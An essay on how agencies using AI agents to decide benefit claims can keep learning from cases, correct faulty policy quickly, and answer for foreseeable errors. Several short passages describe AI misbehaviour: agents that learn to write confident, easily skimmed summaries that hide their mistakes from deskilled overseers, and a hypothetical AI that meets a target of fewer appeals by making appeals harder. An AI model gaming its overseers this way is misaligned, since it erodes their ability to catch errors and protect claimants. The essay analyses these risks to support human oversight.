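In the common law, the legal tradition of England and its former colonies, judges develop many rules by deciding cases. Nineteenth-century manufacturers usually owed nothing to people injured by a faulty product unless those people had bought it directly from them. In 1852, New York's highest court made an exception for a woman who had taken poison that its maker had labelled as a harmless medicine. Later judges extended the exception to a scaffold and a coffee urn, but not to a steam boiler. In 1916, in a case about a car with a defective wheel, Judge Benjamin Cardozo replaced these distinctions with a general rule that makers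 had to take care with any product that would foreseeably endanger its users if badly made.

Nobody in 1852 was thinking about cars, but the rule improved because the judges who could change it kept seeing new situations. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) contrasts this tradition with that of continental Europe, where legislatures set out general rules in advance, as the housing agency does.

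Learning from cases also has faults. New York's courts took 64 years, and their judges learned only from people who sued. Schauer also warns that the case in front of a judge may be unusual, so a rule that suits it may work badly for others.

### Officials who make policy by applying it

Teachers, police officers and welfare workers deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) calls them street-level bureaucrats and argues that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Suppose a law entitles families to help if they "cannot reasonably afford" their rent. If overworked caseworkers start refusing anyone who spends less than 40% of their income on rent, that threshold becomes the policy, even though no legislator voted for it.

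Lipsky did not think these officials knew their clients well. Heavy caseloads made them process people in batches, and at worst they fell back on favouritism and stereotypes. They could also draw the wrong lessons from experience. A teacher with too many pupils may decide they are unmotivated, when the real problem is class size. Clients also hold things back, because insisting on their rights risks antagonising the official they depend on. An agency should therefore check what its caseworkers believe before writing it into policy.

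### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis describe how this discretion moved to the people who design computer systems. Dutch officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. From 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, so an application reached a person only if the student formally objected. Ten years later, there were many complaints and the "customer" had "wholly disappeared from view".

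The people who designed the software still had to interpret the law by defining its vague terms, and a court rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses. Unlike the old officials, the designers could make such choices without ever speaking to a student.

Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Previously, the prosecutor might lower the fine for a driver who could prove that a road sign was missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed that reduction. The collection agency initially left its phone number off the penalty notices. The authorities therefore lost an easy way of finding out that a sign was missing.

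The housing agency's director would similarly stop hearing the questions people ask before they apply, the explanations of people who never appeal, and the problems that two caseworkers find they share. Formal objections would still arrive, but only from people who know enough to file them.

The old Dutch system could be unfair. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials sometimes gave girls less money because they could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. An agency therefore has good reason to stop officials from acting on their hunches, but it needs another way to learn what they used to notice.

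### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. The operators then face the hardest problems without the routine practice that would prepare them.

Classroom teaching cannot fully replace this practice, because knowledge of how a plant behaves "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. The housing agency might not notice a problem until a director who spent ten years as a caseworker is succeeded by someone who has never decided a claim.

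In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues extended this argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". When agents do the work, supervisors spend less time looking for evidence and considering alternatives, so they gradually lose the skills they need to judge that work. They then approve more of it. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make mistakes even harder to spot.

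Unlike losing concentration during a review session, this is a longer-term problem that a break cannot fix.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This shows that supervising agents is harder, but not that people's abilities must decline. Much of the evidence they cite comes from people who used AI for their own work instead of supervising it, and the effect on training is still mostly a prediction.

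### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

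The AI may not have caused all of this fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients could have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon as they withdrew the scope, which can strongly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a heavier workload might explain the result, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient barely changed.

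*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial found no lasting drop in how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
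|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed reliably from its results before. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI and may not have come to depend on it.

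Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, though over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. How people use AI also matters. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback designed to make them think about how they were using an AI assistant later performed about as well on their own as people who had never had one.

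In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm that had automated part of its accounting, and concluded that workers and managers may both fail to notice when staff are losing skills. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, when the firm stopped using the software, its accountants could not do the task, which caused major problems for clients.

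### Doing a task and setting policy for it

None of these studies tested whether people write worse policies after they stop deciding cases. Finding a polyp is mostly a matter of looking carefully, but a director writing an income limit also needs to understand budgets, law and what legislators want. Deciding claims teaches little of that, and many policy-makers have never done the work they regulate.

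Aviation is a closer comparison. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to understand a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A director needs similar abilities when refusals suddenly rise. She may not need to read bank statements quickly, but she has to think of possible explanations, and someone who has seen the case of the cleaner with four employers will probably suspect the payslip rule sooner.

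A policy-setter's knowledge can also become outdated even if she keeps her skills. A director who decided claims in 2015 may remember them well and still know little about how people earn money now. This is probably a greater danger for policy-setters than forgetting how to process a claim.

### What complete records can reveal

Defenders of automation can reply that caseworkers see very little of what a policy does. At ten minutes a claim, a caseworker decides about 12,000 claims in 2,000 hours. Foster carers make one claim in 2,000, so she sees only about six of theirs and may not connect them. The agents handle 5,000 claims from foster carers in the same time, so an analyst could compare refusals across every source of income and find the pattern in an afternoon.

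Agents can also keep better records than caseworkers do, including claimants' explanations and the agents' own interpretations of the rules. A director could then find out how many fathers with shared custody applied last month, which no caseworker could tell her.

For common problems, complete records are better than anyone's memory, but a high refusal rate does not show that the refusals are wrong. The agents may refuse every foster carer because her allowance puts her over the income limit, just as they refuse people whose wages put them over it. Someone has to realise that the allowance is meant for the child. Agents might point this out themselves, but if they misunderstand the allowance, they may file the refusals as routine.

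Records also leave out people who never apply, and they contain only the information the agents chose to request. The director therefore learns most by both reading cases and analysing records. She can notice something puzzling in one claim, then use the records to find out how many other families it affects.

### Keeping people in contact with cases

The simplest remedy is to have people decide some claims from scratch, without seeing the agents' answer. Reserving 0.5% of the housing agency's claims for this would mean 25 out of every 5,000. At ten minutes each, they would take 250 minutes, a little over four times the reviewer time the agency now has. At half an hour each, they would take 12.5 hours.

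The agency could compare this with cheaper arrangements over a working year of 2,000 hours, in which the agents receive ten million claims. The figures assume ten minutes a claim.

| Arrangement | Claims people decide | Staff hours | Expected claims from foster carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve 0.5% of claims | 50,000 | 8,333 | 25 |
| Reserve 0.05% of claims | 5,000 | 833 | 2.5 |
| Ten policy staff decide claims one day a month | 5,760 | 960 | 2.9 |

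The full 0.5% would need more than four full-time caseworkers, who would still have to pass on what they learned. Having policy staff decide claims takes far less staff time and gives the knowledge directly to people who can use it. The policy staff would have about a 94% chance of coming across at least one foster carer in a year. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI and rotation between tasks.

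The agency should choose these claims at random, because staff who see only the hardest ones may come to think that every family is unusual. It should also keep some experienced caseworkers, since a day of casework a month won't make anyone an expert. Practising on old claims would be cheaper, but it may not prepare staff for problems that nobody has noticed yet. Bainbridge made a similar point about simulators, which can't reproduce unknown faults.

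The agency can also learn about cases by studying appeals, not just deciding them. For each successful appeal, staff could record whether the agents got a fact wrong, the rule failed to cover the situation, or the rule worked as written but did harm nobody intended. Factual errors call for better agents, and the other two problems call for a better policy. Bovens and Zouridis also propose hardship clauses, which let people point out circumstances the system ignores, and panels of users who help improve it. Managers still have to act on what they hear, which Australian officials failed to do with Robodebt.

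Interviews can reach people who never appeal. The agency could phone 500 people a year who abandoned a claim or accepted a refusal, and speak to each for an hour. Someone who doesn't decide claims should make the calls, because people may not speak freely to an official who could refuse them again. To find families who never applied, the interviewers would have to go through food banks, schools and tenants' groups.

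## How fast policy can be corrected

Suppose an interviewer at the housing agency learns in June that families have been giving up since March because of a badly worded letter. The agency's agents will keep sending that letter until the agency agrees on new wording and gets them to use it.

### Three parts of the delay

The revision lag is the time people take to detect a fault, agree on a correction and put it into effect. The harm grows with the total:

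added wrong decisions = decisions per day × rise in error rate × days of lag.

With 20 hours of reviewer time a day, the housing agency would decide 100,000 claims a day. If its error rate rose by half a percentage point, it would make 500 extra mistakes a day, or 45,000 over a 90-day lag. If the error rate instead climbed steadily to that level over the 90 days, the total would be half as large.

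Detection alone can take most of that time. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. Reviewers would need to read about 6,600 randomly chosen claims to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten minutes each, that would take all of the agency's reviewer time for 55 days, during which the agents would make 27,500 extra mistakes.

Counting refusals can be much faster. If the agents normally refuse 20,000 claims a day and all the extra mistakes are refusals, the total rises to 20,500. Chance alone would push it above 20,380 only about once every two years, so an alarm set at that level would probably go off on the first day. A higher total gives reviewers a reason to read that day's refusals immediately, but it doesn't show that the refusals are wrong. Real totals also change with layoffs and the seasons.

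### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and did not test the function again. In July 2012, it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old function, but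 a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the exchange's programme began on 1 August, seven of the eight servers worked correctly. On the other server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In response to 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and made 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

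Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders.

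Technicians then searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made Power Peg run on those as well. They could have stopped the losses without understanding the fault by disconnecting the router, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Limits and automatic halts

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds", orders of abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

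Exchanges also halt trading automatically. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, each US share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. IFLR's *PRIMER* describes halts for the whole market, which depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day.

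These halts give people time to find out what is happening without requiring anyone to diagnose the problem first. But a band based on the last five minutes moves with the price, so a slow decline may never trigger a halt. The housing agency would have the same problem if it compared each day's refusals only with the previous week's. It should also compare them with a fixed period in which reviewers had checked that the agents were working well.

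### Waymo's freeway pauses

In 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo has twice stopped its cars from using freeways while it worked on a fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives the dates of the first correction.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo's field safety committee restricts freeway driving |
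| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the cars' software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |

The restriction came a day after the incidents, and the full software update took another 41 days. The problem returned even after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

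Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The later incidents suggest this was not enough. The dates are not entirely clear, though, because Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates a three-car incident to 5 November, before the update.

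California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. It recalled all 4,488 vehicles, but on 30 November it still had no lasting remedy for the fault involving closed freeway lanes. A second recall concerned how the cars respond to police directing traffic. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

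Waymo could pause quickly partly because it owns the whole fleet and its cars could keep using city streets. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the pause may make some passengers less safe if they switch to ordinary cars. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driverless driving, so it is weak evidence of how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

### Why a policy stops working

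A policy can go wrong without anyone changing its text, for example when the incoming information changes. If an employer starts paying wages weekly and the agents still read each payment as a month's income, families who earn too much may appear to qualify.

People also adapt to rules. Once claimants learn that the agency ignores loans from relatives, some may start describing gifts as loans. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked Claude into steep discounts, and it lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. Good results with one group of users may not last when others try harder to exploit the system.

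Software updates can also change how a policy is applied. Waymo's cars were always supposed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, but *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces a failure to do so to a software release in August 2025. Waymo updated the affected cars that November. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the violations it is examining happened afterwards. The housing agency should treat a new model as a new policy and repeat its tests, even if the written rules stay the same.

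### Limiting the damage before a fix is ready

A rate limit reduces the number of wrong decisions an operation can make before someone notices. The housing agency could apply one to each reason for refusal. If the agents began refusing 4,000 people a day for a reason they had rarely used, the software would let the first 100 refusals through and hold the rest. This would also slow down a legitimate new rule, so the agency would need to raise the limit when it expected a change.

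An automatic pause must leave the system in a safe state. Stopping every decision would leave eligible families without rent money, so the agency should pause refusals and demands for repayment while payments continue. The agency would then pay some ineligible people during a false alarm, which gives it a reason not to set the alarm's threshold too low.

Staged release means using a new version on a small share of cases first. If the agency tried a new model on 1% of claims for a week, a half-point rise in errors would cause about 35 extra mistakes instead of the 3,500 from a full release. As the earlier calculation shows, reviewers would have to read nearly all of those 7,000 claims to detect such a small rise. They could save time by running the old and new models on the same claims and reading only the ones on which they disagree. If the models disagreed on 1% of the claims, reading all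 70 would take less than 12 hours.

Knight also released its code in stages, adding it to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not test the reused switch under real orders. A July trial of a housing policy could likewise miss a fault that affects only students, who apply in September.

Expiry dates force people to reconsider a policy even if nobody has noticed a fault. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, the brokerage regulator FINRA expects firms to make sure temporary changes to trading limits revert to the earlier values. Expiry dates work well for temporary measures but are too slow to be the main protection against faults. If a policy lasts a year and a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the fault will run for six months on average before the policy expires. At 500 extra mistakes a day,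 that is about 90,000. The agency also has to decide what happens when a rule expires, because families still need an answer if the income limit lapses.

The most useful protection is the authority to suspend part of an operation before a replacement is ready. Waymo's field safety committee could restrict freeway driving on 19 May, 20 days before its safety board decided on a recall. A senior caseworker at the housing agency could have similar authority to stop one kind of refusal for two weeks, and the director could extend the suspension. If no one is willing to use such authority, a known fault can continue for years, as happened with Robodebt.

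### Actions that a correction cannot undo

The formula for revision lag counts wrong decisions, but some are much easier to repair than others. After the agency corrects a policy, its agents can rerun all 9 million claims from a 90-day lag, far too many for caseworkers to reread, and list those with a different result. The agency could then pay the families it had wrongly refused, if it had kept the records and could still find the families.

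The agency could not give a family back their flat once the landlord had let it to someone else. If an agent had sent the landlord a claimant's medical records, the agency could ask him to delete them but couldn't make him forget what he had read. Knight had a similar problem after it stopped the router. It still owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

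Delaying an irreversible action helps only if the agency can find the fault during the delay. Holding refusals for a day would stop many mistakes if an alarm revealed the fault that morning, but very few if the agency needed 55 days of random checks to find it. Since families cannot wait 55 days, the agency needs either to detect faults faster or to have a person decide the cases that could lead to eviction.

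### Letting AI revise the policy

AI could shorten every part of the lag. It might notice that refusals of self-employed people have risen, trace the increase to a new payroll format, write a correction and test it overnight on a million old claims. If the agency adopted the correction on the second day instead of the ninetieth, it would prevent 44,000 of the 45,000 extra mistakes.

The director could approve each proposed revision herself. This would work well for a few important changes a month, but if the AI proposed 40 a day, she would have the same trouble reviewing rules that her caseworkers have reviewing claims. Each approval would also matter more than a decision on one claim. If she approved a revision that raised the error rate by two percentage points, and nobody noticed for 90 days, it would cause 180,000 mistakes and cancel the benefit of about four good revisions.

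Letting the AI adopt revisions itself would move people another step away from the cases. The director would already have lost the feedback that comes from casework, and now she would set goals for an AI that writes the agents' rules instead of writing them herself. If she told the AI to reduce successful appeals, it might make appealing harder, and this would become official policy for every agent. The agency's decisions could still reflect the legislators' reasons, but she would be less able to check whether they did.

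The later version of the vending machine experiment included a simple form of this arrangement, with a second AI agent acting as the shopkeeper's "CEO". Anthropic had also improved the models and other tools, so the better results in its own offices do not show that the AI manager helped. At the *Wall Street Journal*, people still exploited the system despite the AI manager, and the shop lost money.

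A sensible compromise is to give AI more power to suspend parts of a policy than to change them. It could suspend a type of refusal immediately, draft a correction and show the director which families would get a different answer. It could also adjust minor settings, such as when to send a reminder, within limits set by people. People would still decide who qualifies for help. Even restoring an earlier version of the policy should require a test, since Knight made its problem worse by removing new code.

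### Why lawmakers take longer

Public rule-making is slow by comparison. The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The Federal Register (2010) published the final version in November, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. More than a year later, Knight still lacked adequate controls. The EU's AI Act has taken longer, with the European Commission proposing it in April 2021 and its rules for benefits systems not applying until December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, a poor assumption for agents that adapt as they work.

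Some of this delay prevents mistakes. If the housing agency publishes a draft rule, a foster care association can point out that the rule would wrongly count carers' allowances as income before any family suffers from it. Faster revision after launch can't fully replace this early warning, because the agency may take months to notice the same fault in its results.

Slow procedures also give people a say in rules that affect them and time to plan for changes. Legislators have to defend their choices in public, and opponents have time to persuade them otherwise. An AI that rewrote the limit overnight might choose a better figure, but it would bypass people who had a right to argue about it.

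These reasons apply much more strongly to changing who qualifies than to stopping a faulty process. The law already treats the two differently. US agencies normally have to invite comments on a new rule but can skip this step for good cause. California restricted Waymo's cars without waiting for a new rule about construction zones. Suspensions can be abused, however. If the housing director suspended all demands for repayment and kept renewing the suspension, she would in effect cancel debts that the legislature wanted her to collect. She should therefore have to publish each suspension and get the legislature's approval to extend it past a fixed date.

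## Who is responsible for errors a policy was expected to make

The housing agency can suspend a faulty process within a day, but some errors come from a process that is working as planned. Anyone who sets a policy for uncertain cases can expect it to get some of them wrong. The share she can expect it to get wrong is the policy's foreseeable error rate, which she often knows before the first case arrives.

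### Two thresholds for fraud

Suppose the agency expects a million claims, 10,000 of them fraudulent. Its agents give each claim a fraud score, and the director has to choose the score at which they flag the claim and stop payment while someone investigates.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 8,000 (80%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
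| Honest claims flagged | 19,800 (2%) | 2,970 (0.3%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 71% | 37% |
| Hours to check every flag | 4,633 | 1,328 |

The last row is based on ten minutes of review per flag. The agency has 200 hours of reviewer time for a million claims, so its reviewers could check about 15% of the flags under the stricter threshold and 4% under the looser one.

Moving to the looser threshold catches 3,000 more fraudulent claims but flags 16,830 more honest ones, or 5.6 for each extra fraud caught. The director should choose it only if missing a fraudulent claim is at least 5.6 times as bad as flagging an honest one. As *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points out, a threshold encodes this kind of value judgement even if the scores are accurate.

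Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when acting on uncertain evidence "inductive risk". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats how much of this risk to accept as an ethical choice, which people can challenge even when a decision applies the resulting threshold correctly. A claimant could accept that her score was 83 and still object that a threshold of 80 leads to too many false accusations.

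The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what follows it. A phone call takes a few minutes of an honest claimant's time, but *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how false accusations of benefit fraud have led to bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma. Under either threshold, the director knows that more than a third of the people her agents flag are honest, so she cannot justify treating a flag as proof.

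### Intended and foreseen errors

The director does not want her agents to flag honest people. Many philosophers think harming someone on purpose is usually worse than accepting the same harm as a side effect. One test of the difference is whether the plan would still work if the harm never happened. If the director chose the looser threshold to catch fraud, her plan would still work without the wrongful flags. It would fail without them if she chose that threshold to frighten people out of applying.

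A well-meaning director still knows roughly how many honest people each threshold will wrongly flag. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that executives who did not foresee a particular mistake cannot plead ignorance if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The director meant no harm, but she still has to show that catching 3,000 more frauds was worth 16,830 more wrongful flags.

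### Risk beforehand and complaints afterwards

In contractualism, a moral theory T. M. Scanlon developed, an action's rightness depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so sparing any number of people a headache cannot justify letting one person die. They disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by the chance of harm each person faces beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the harm someone ends up suffering (*ex post*).

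Johann Frick defends the first view with an example that Rüger (2018) describes and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second, although about 1,000 children will die, because it is the better bet for each child individually.

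The director could apply this reasoning to honest claimants. Suppose each fraud she stops saves $5,000, and the agency uses the savings to increase honest claimants' payments. The looser threshold saves an extra $15 million, which gives each honest claimant about $15 more but raises their risk of a wrongful flag by 1.7 percentage points. Honest claimants gain on average only if a wrongful flag costs them less than about $890. If it typically costs $3,000 in late fees and lost rent money, every honest claimant has reason to reject the looser threshold.

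Dividing the $15 million by the 16,830 extra wrongful flags gives the same $890. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) that when risks are spread evenly, judging them beforehand leads to roughly the same result as adding up everyone's gains and losses, the method contractualists wanted to avoid.

The *ex post* view gives full weight to the complaint of whoever is wrongly flagged. Even under the stricter threshold, someone will lose $3,000 or perhaps her home, while each of the others saves about $25. If her complaint settles the matter, the agency cannot use that threshold either. Fried points out that almost any useful activity would fail this test, a result the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock".

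Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that compensation can break the gridlock. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. If $500,000 would make up for the injury and the risk was one in a million, an airline could pay Jeb $500,000 after the injury or pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance. The payments have the same expected value, so Endörfer thinks the *ex ante* view gives no reason to prefer paying Jeb after the injury, and he finds it callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents.

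Under the stricter threshold, paying every honest claimant $9 in advance would cost $8.9 million, the same as paying $3,000 to each of the 2,970 people wrongly flagged. A defender of the *ex ante* view could reply that people prefer protection against a large loss. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would overcome this preference, but this answer is less convincing for people who can barely pay their rent. An extra $9 would change little for them, while $3,000 might let them keep their home. Both views can therefore support compensating the people the agency actually harms.

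### Statistical and identified victims

People often feel more strongly about a harm when they know who will suffer it. Scanlon imagines Jones, who is trapped under live transmission wires and in severe pain. Freeing him now would stop hundreds of millions of people from watching the World Cup for 20 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him. But he would let a company that takes precautions build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried argues that the cases differ mainly because Jones's suffering is immediate and we know who he is. She thinks this explains our reaction better than it justifies a separate moral rule.

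Whether a harm seems certain also depends on how it is described. A flu vaccine that kills one person in a million is very safe for each recipient, but giving it to ten million people will probably kill about ten of them. Likewise, "a 0.3% risk" and "2,970 honest people" describe the same threshold. Quoting only the percentage does not make the director's policy more acceptable.

Frick gives special weight to identified victims. He would reject a third vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 known children because of their genes, even though the expected number of deaths is the same as for the second. Rüger asks what happens if doctors have tested the children but lost the results. Exactly 1,000 children would still die, but as far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival. Frick's reasoning would now allow the vaccine, and Rüger objects that losing the test results should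 not change whether the vaccine is allowed.

This is a practical problem for the housing agency, because the less it knows about which people its agents misjudge, the easier its policy would be to justify. Frick partly avoids this by excusing ignorance only when finding out would take more resources than people can reasonably be expected to spend. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. On that view, a foster carer whom the agents always flag arguably has a full-strength complaint, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

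### Errors that the agency could have prevented

Suppose an audit sorts the 2,970 wrongful flags into three groups. About 500 were on foster carers, an error that testing pairs of claims would have exposed. Another 1,000 were on people whom a phone call would have cleared before their payments stopped. In the remaining 1,470 cases, the evidence pointed to fraud until new facts emerged months later.

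If a call costs $10, phoning all 7,970 flagged claimants would cost about $80,000 and prevent $3 million of harm. Fried (2012) argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that weighing costs against benefits is currently the only available standard for how careful people must be when they do something useful but risky. By that standard, the agency should have made the calls. Yunmeng Cai, whose work Endörfer discusses, reaches a similar conclusion within contractualism, arguing that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. An agency without enough staff to make the calls could keep paying claimants until it reached them.

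The director has a good defence for the last 1,470 errors if her threshold was justified and no reasonable precaution would have prevented them. In that case, she did not wrong these claimants by exposing them to the risk. But they lost money because of a policy that benefits everyone else, and the agency still has to clear them once it learns they were honest.

### The same error rate, concentrated on one group

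Suppose caseworkers also used to flag 0.3% of honest claims. Their errors and the agents' errors can still affect people very differently, so the director might be wrong to say that her agents are no worse.

Foster carers make about 500 of the million claims, or 0.05%. If the agents wrongly flag all of these, foster carers would receive about a sixth of all wrongful flags. The other 2,470 wrongful flags would amount to only 0.25% of the remaining honest claims.

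Applying again would not help the foster carers either, because the agents would flag all 500 of them both times. If errors were random, the agents would wrongly flag only about nine of the 990,000 honest claimants twice in a row.

A uniform threshold does not make this fair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) describes hypothetical officials who detain every defendant with a risk score of eight or more. At a score of eight, a Black defendant has a 40% chance of being wrongly detained and a white defendant a 20% chance. By applying the same threshold to both, the officials are in effect treating wrongful detention as less serious for Black defendants. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right to be "treated as an individual" as a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. On that reading, the foster carers could complain that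 their share was unfair even if the agents had read every page of their files.

Caseworkers can make correlated errors too, especially if they share a prejudice or use the same bad manual. The director should therefore compare people and agents group by group. If the agents do better for everyone except foster carers, she should exempt foster carers from the automatic flag instead of going back to the old system. Even if the agents make no more errors overall than the caseworkers did, that does not excuse errors the agency could remove with one change to its policy.

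Errors can also be correlated in time. One system might reliably flag 2,970 honest people, while another has a 0.3% chance of flagging all 990,000 and otherwise flags none, so both have the same expected number of false flags. Zameska discusses a principle, "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", that would treat such cases alike. But at the agency the losses would not be equal, because checking 990,000 flags would take 165,000 hours and families would lose their homes while they waited.

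### Herbert and the biased hiring system

Tracing depends on finding a responsible person, but "responsibility" has several meanings. Kozlovski distinguishes them using the example of Herbert, a manager with the final say over hiring. Herbert hires Abigail and rejects April. April complains of ethnic discrimination, and a panel finds Herbert responsible.

The panel could mean that Herbert deserves blame or punishment (accountability), that he is the one who must explain and justify the decision (answerability), or that the decision reflects his own values and shows him to be a person who discriminates (attributability).

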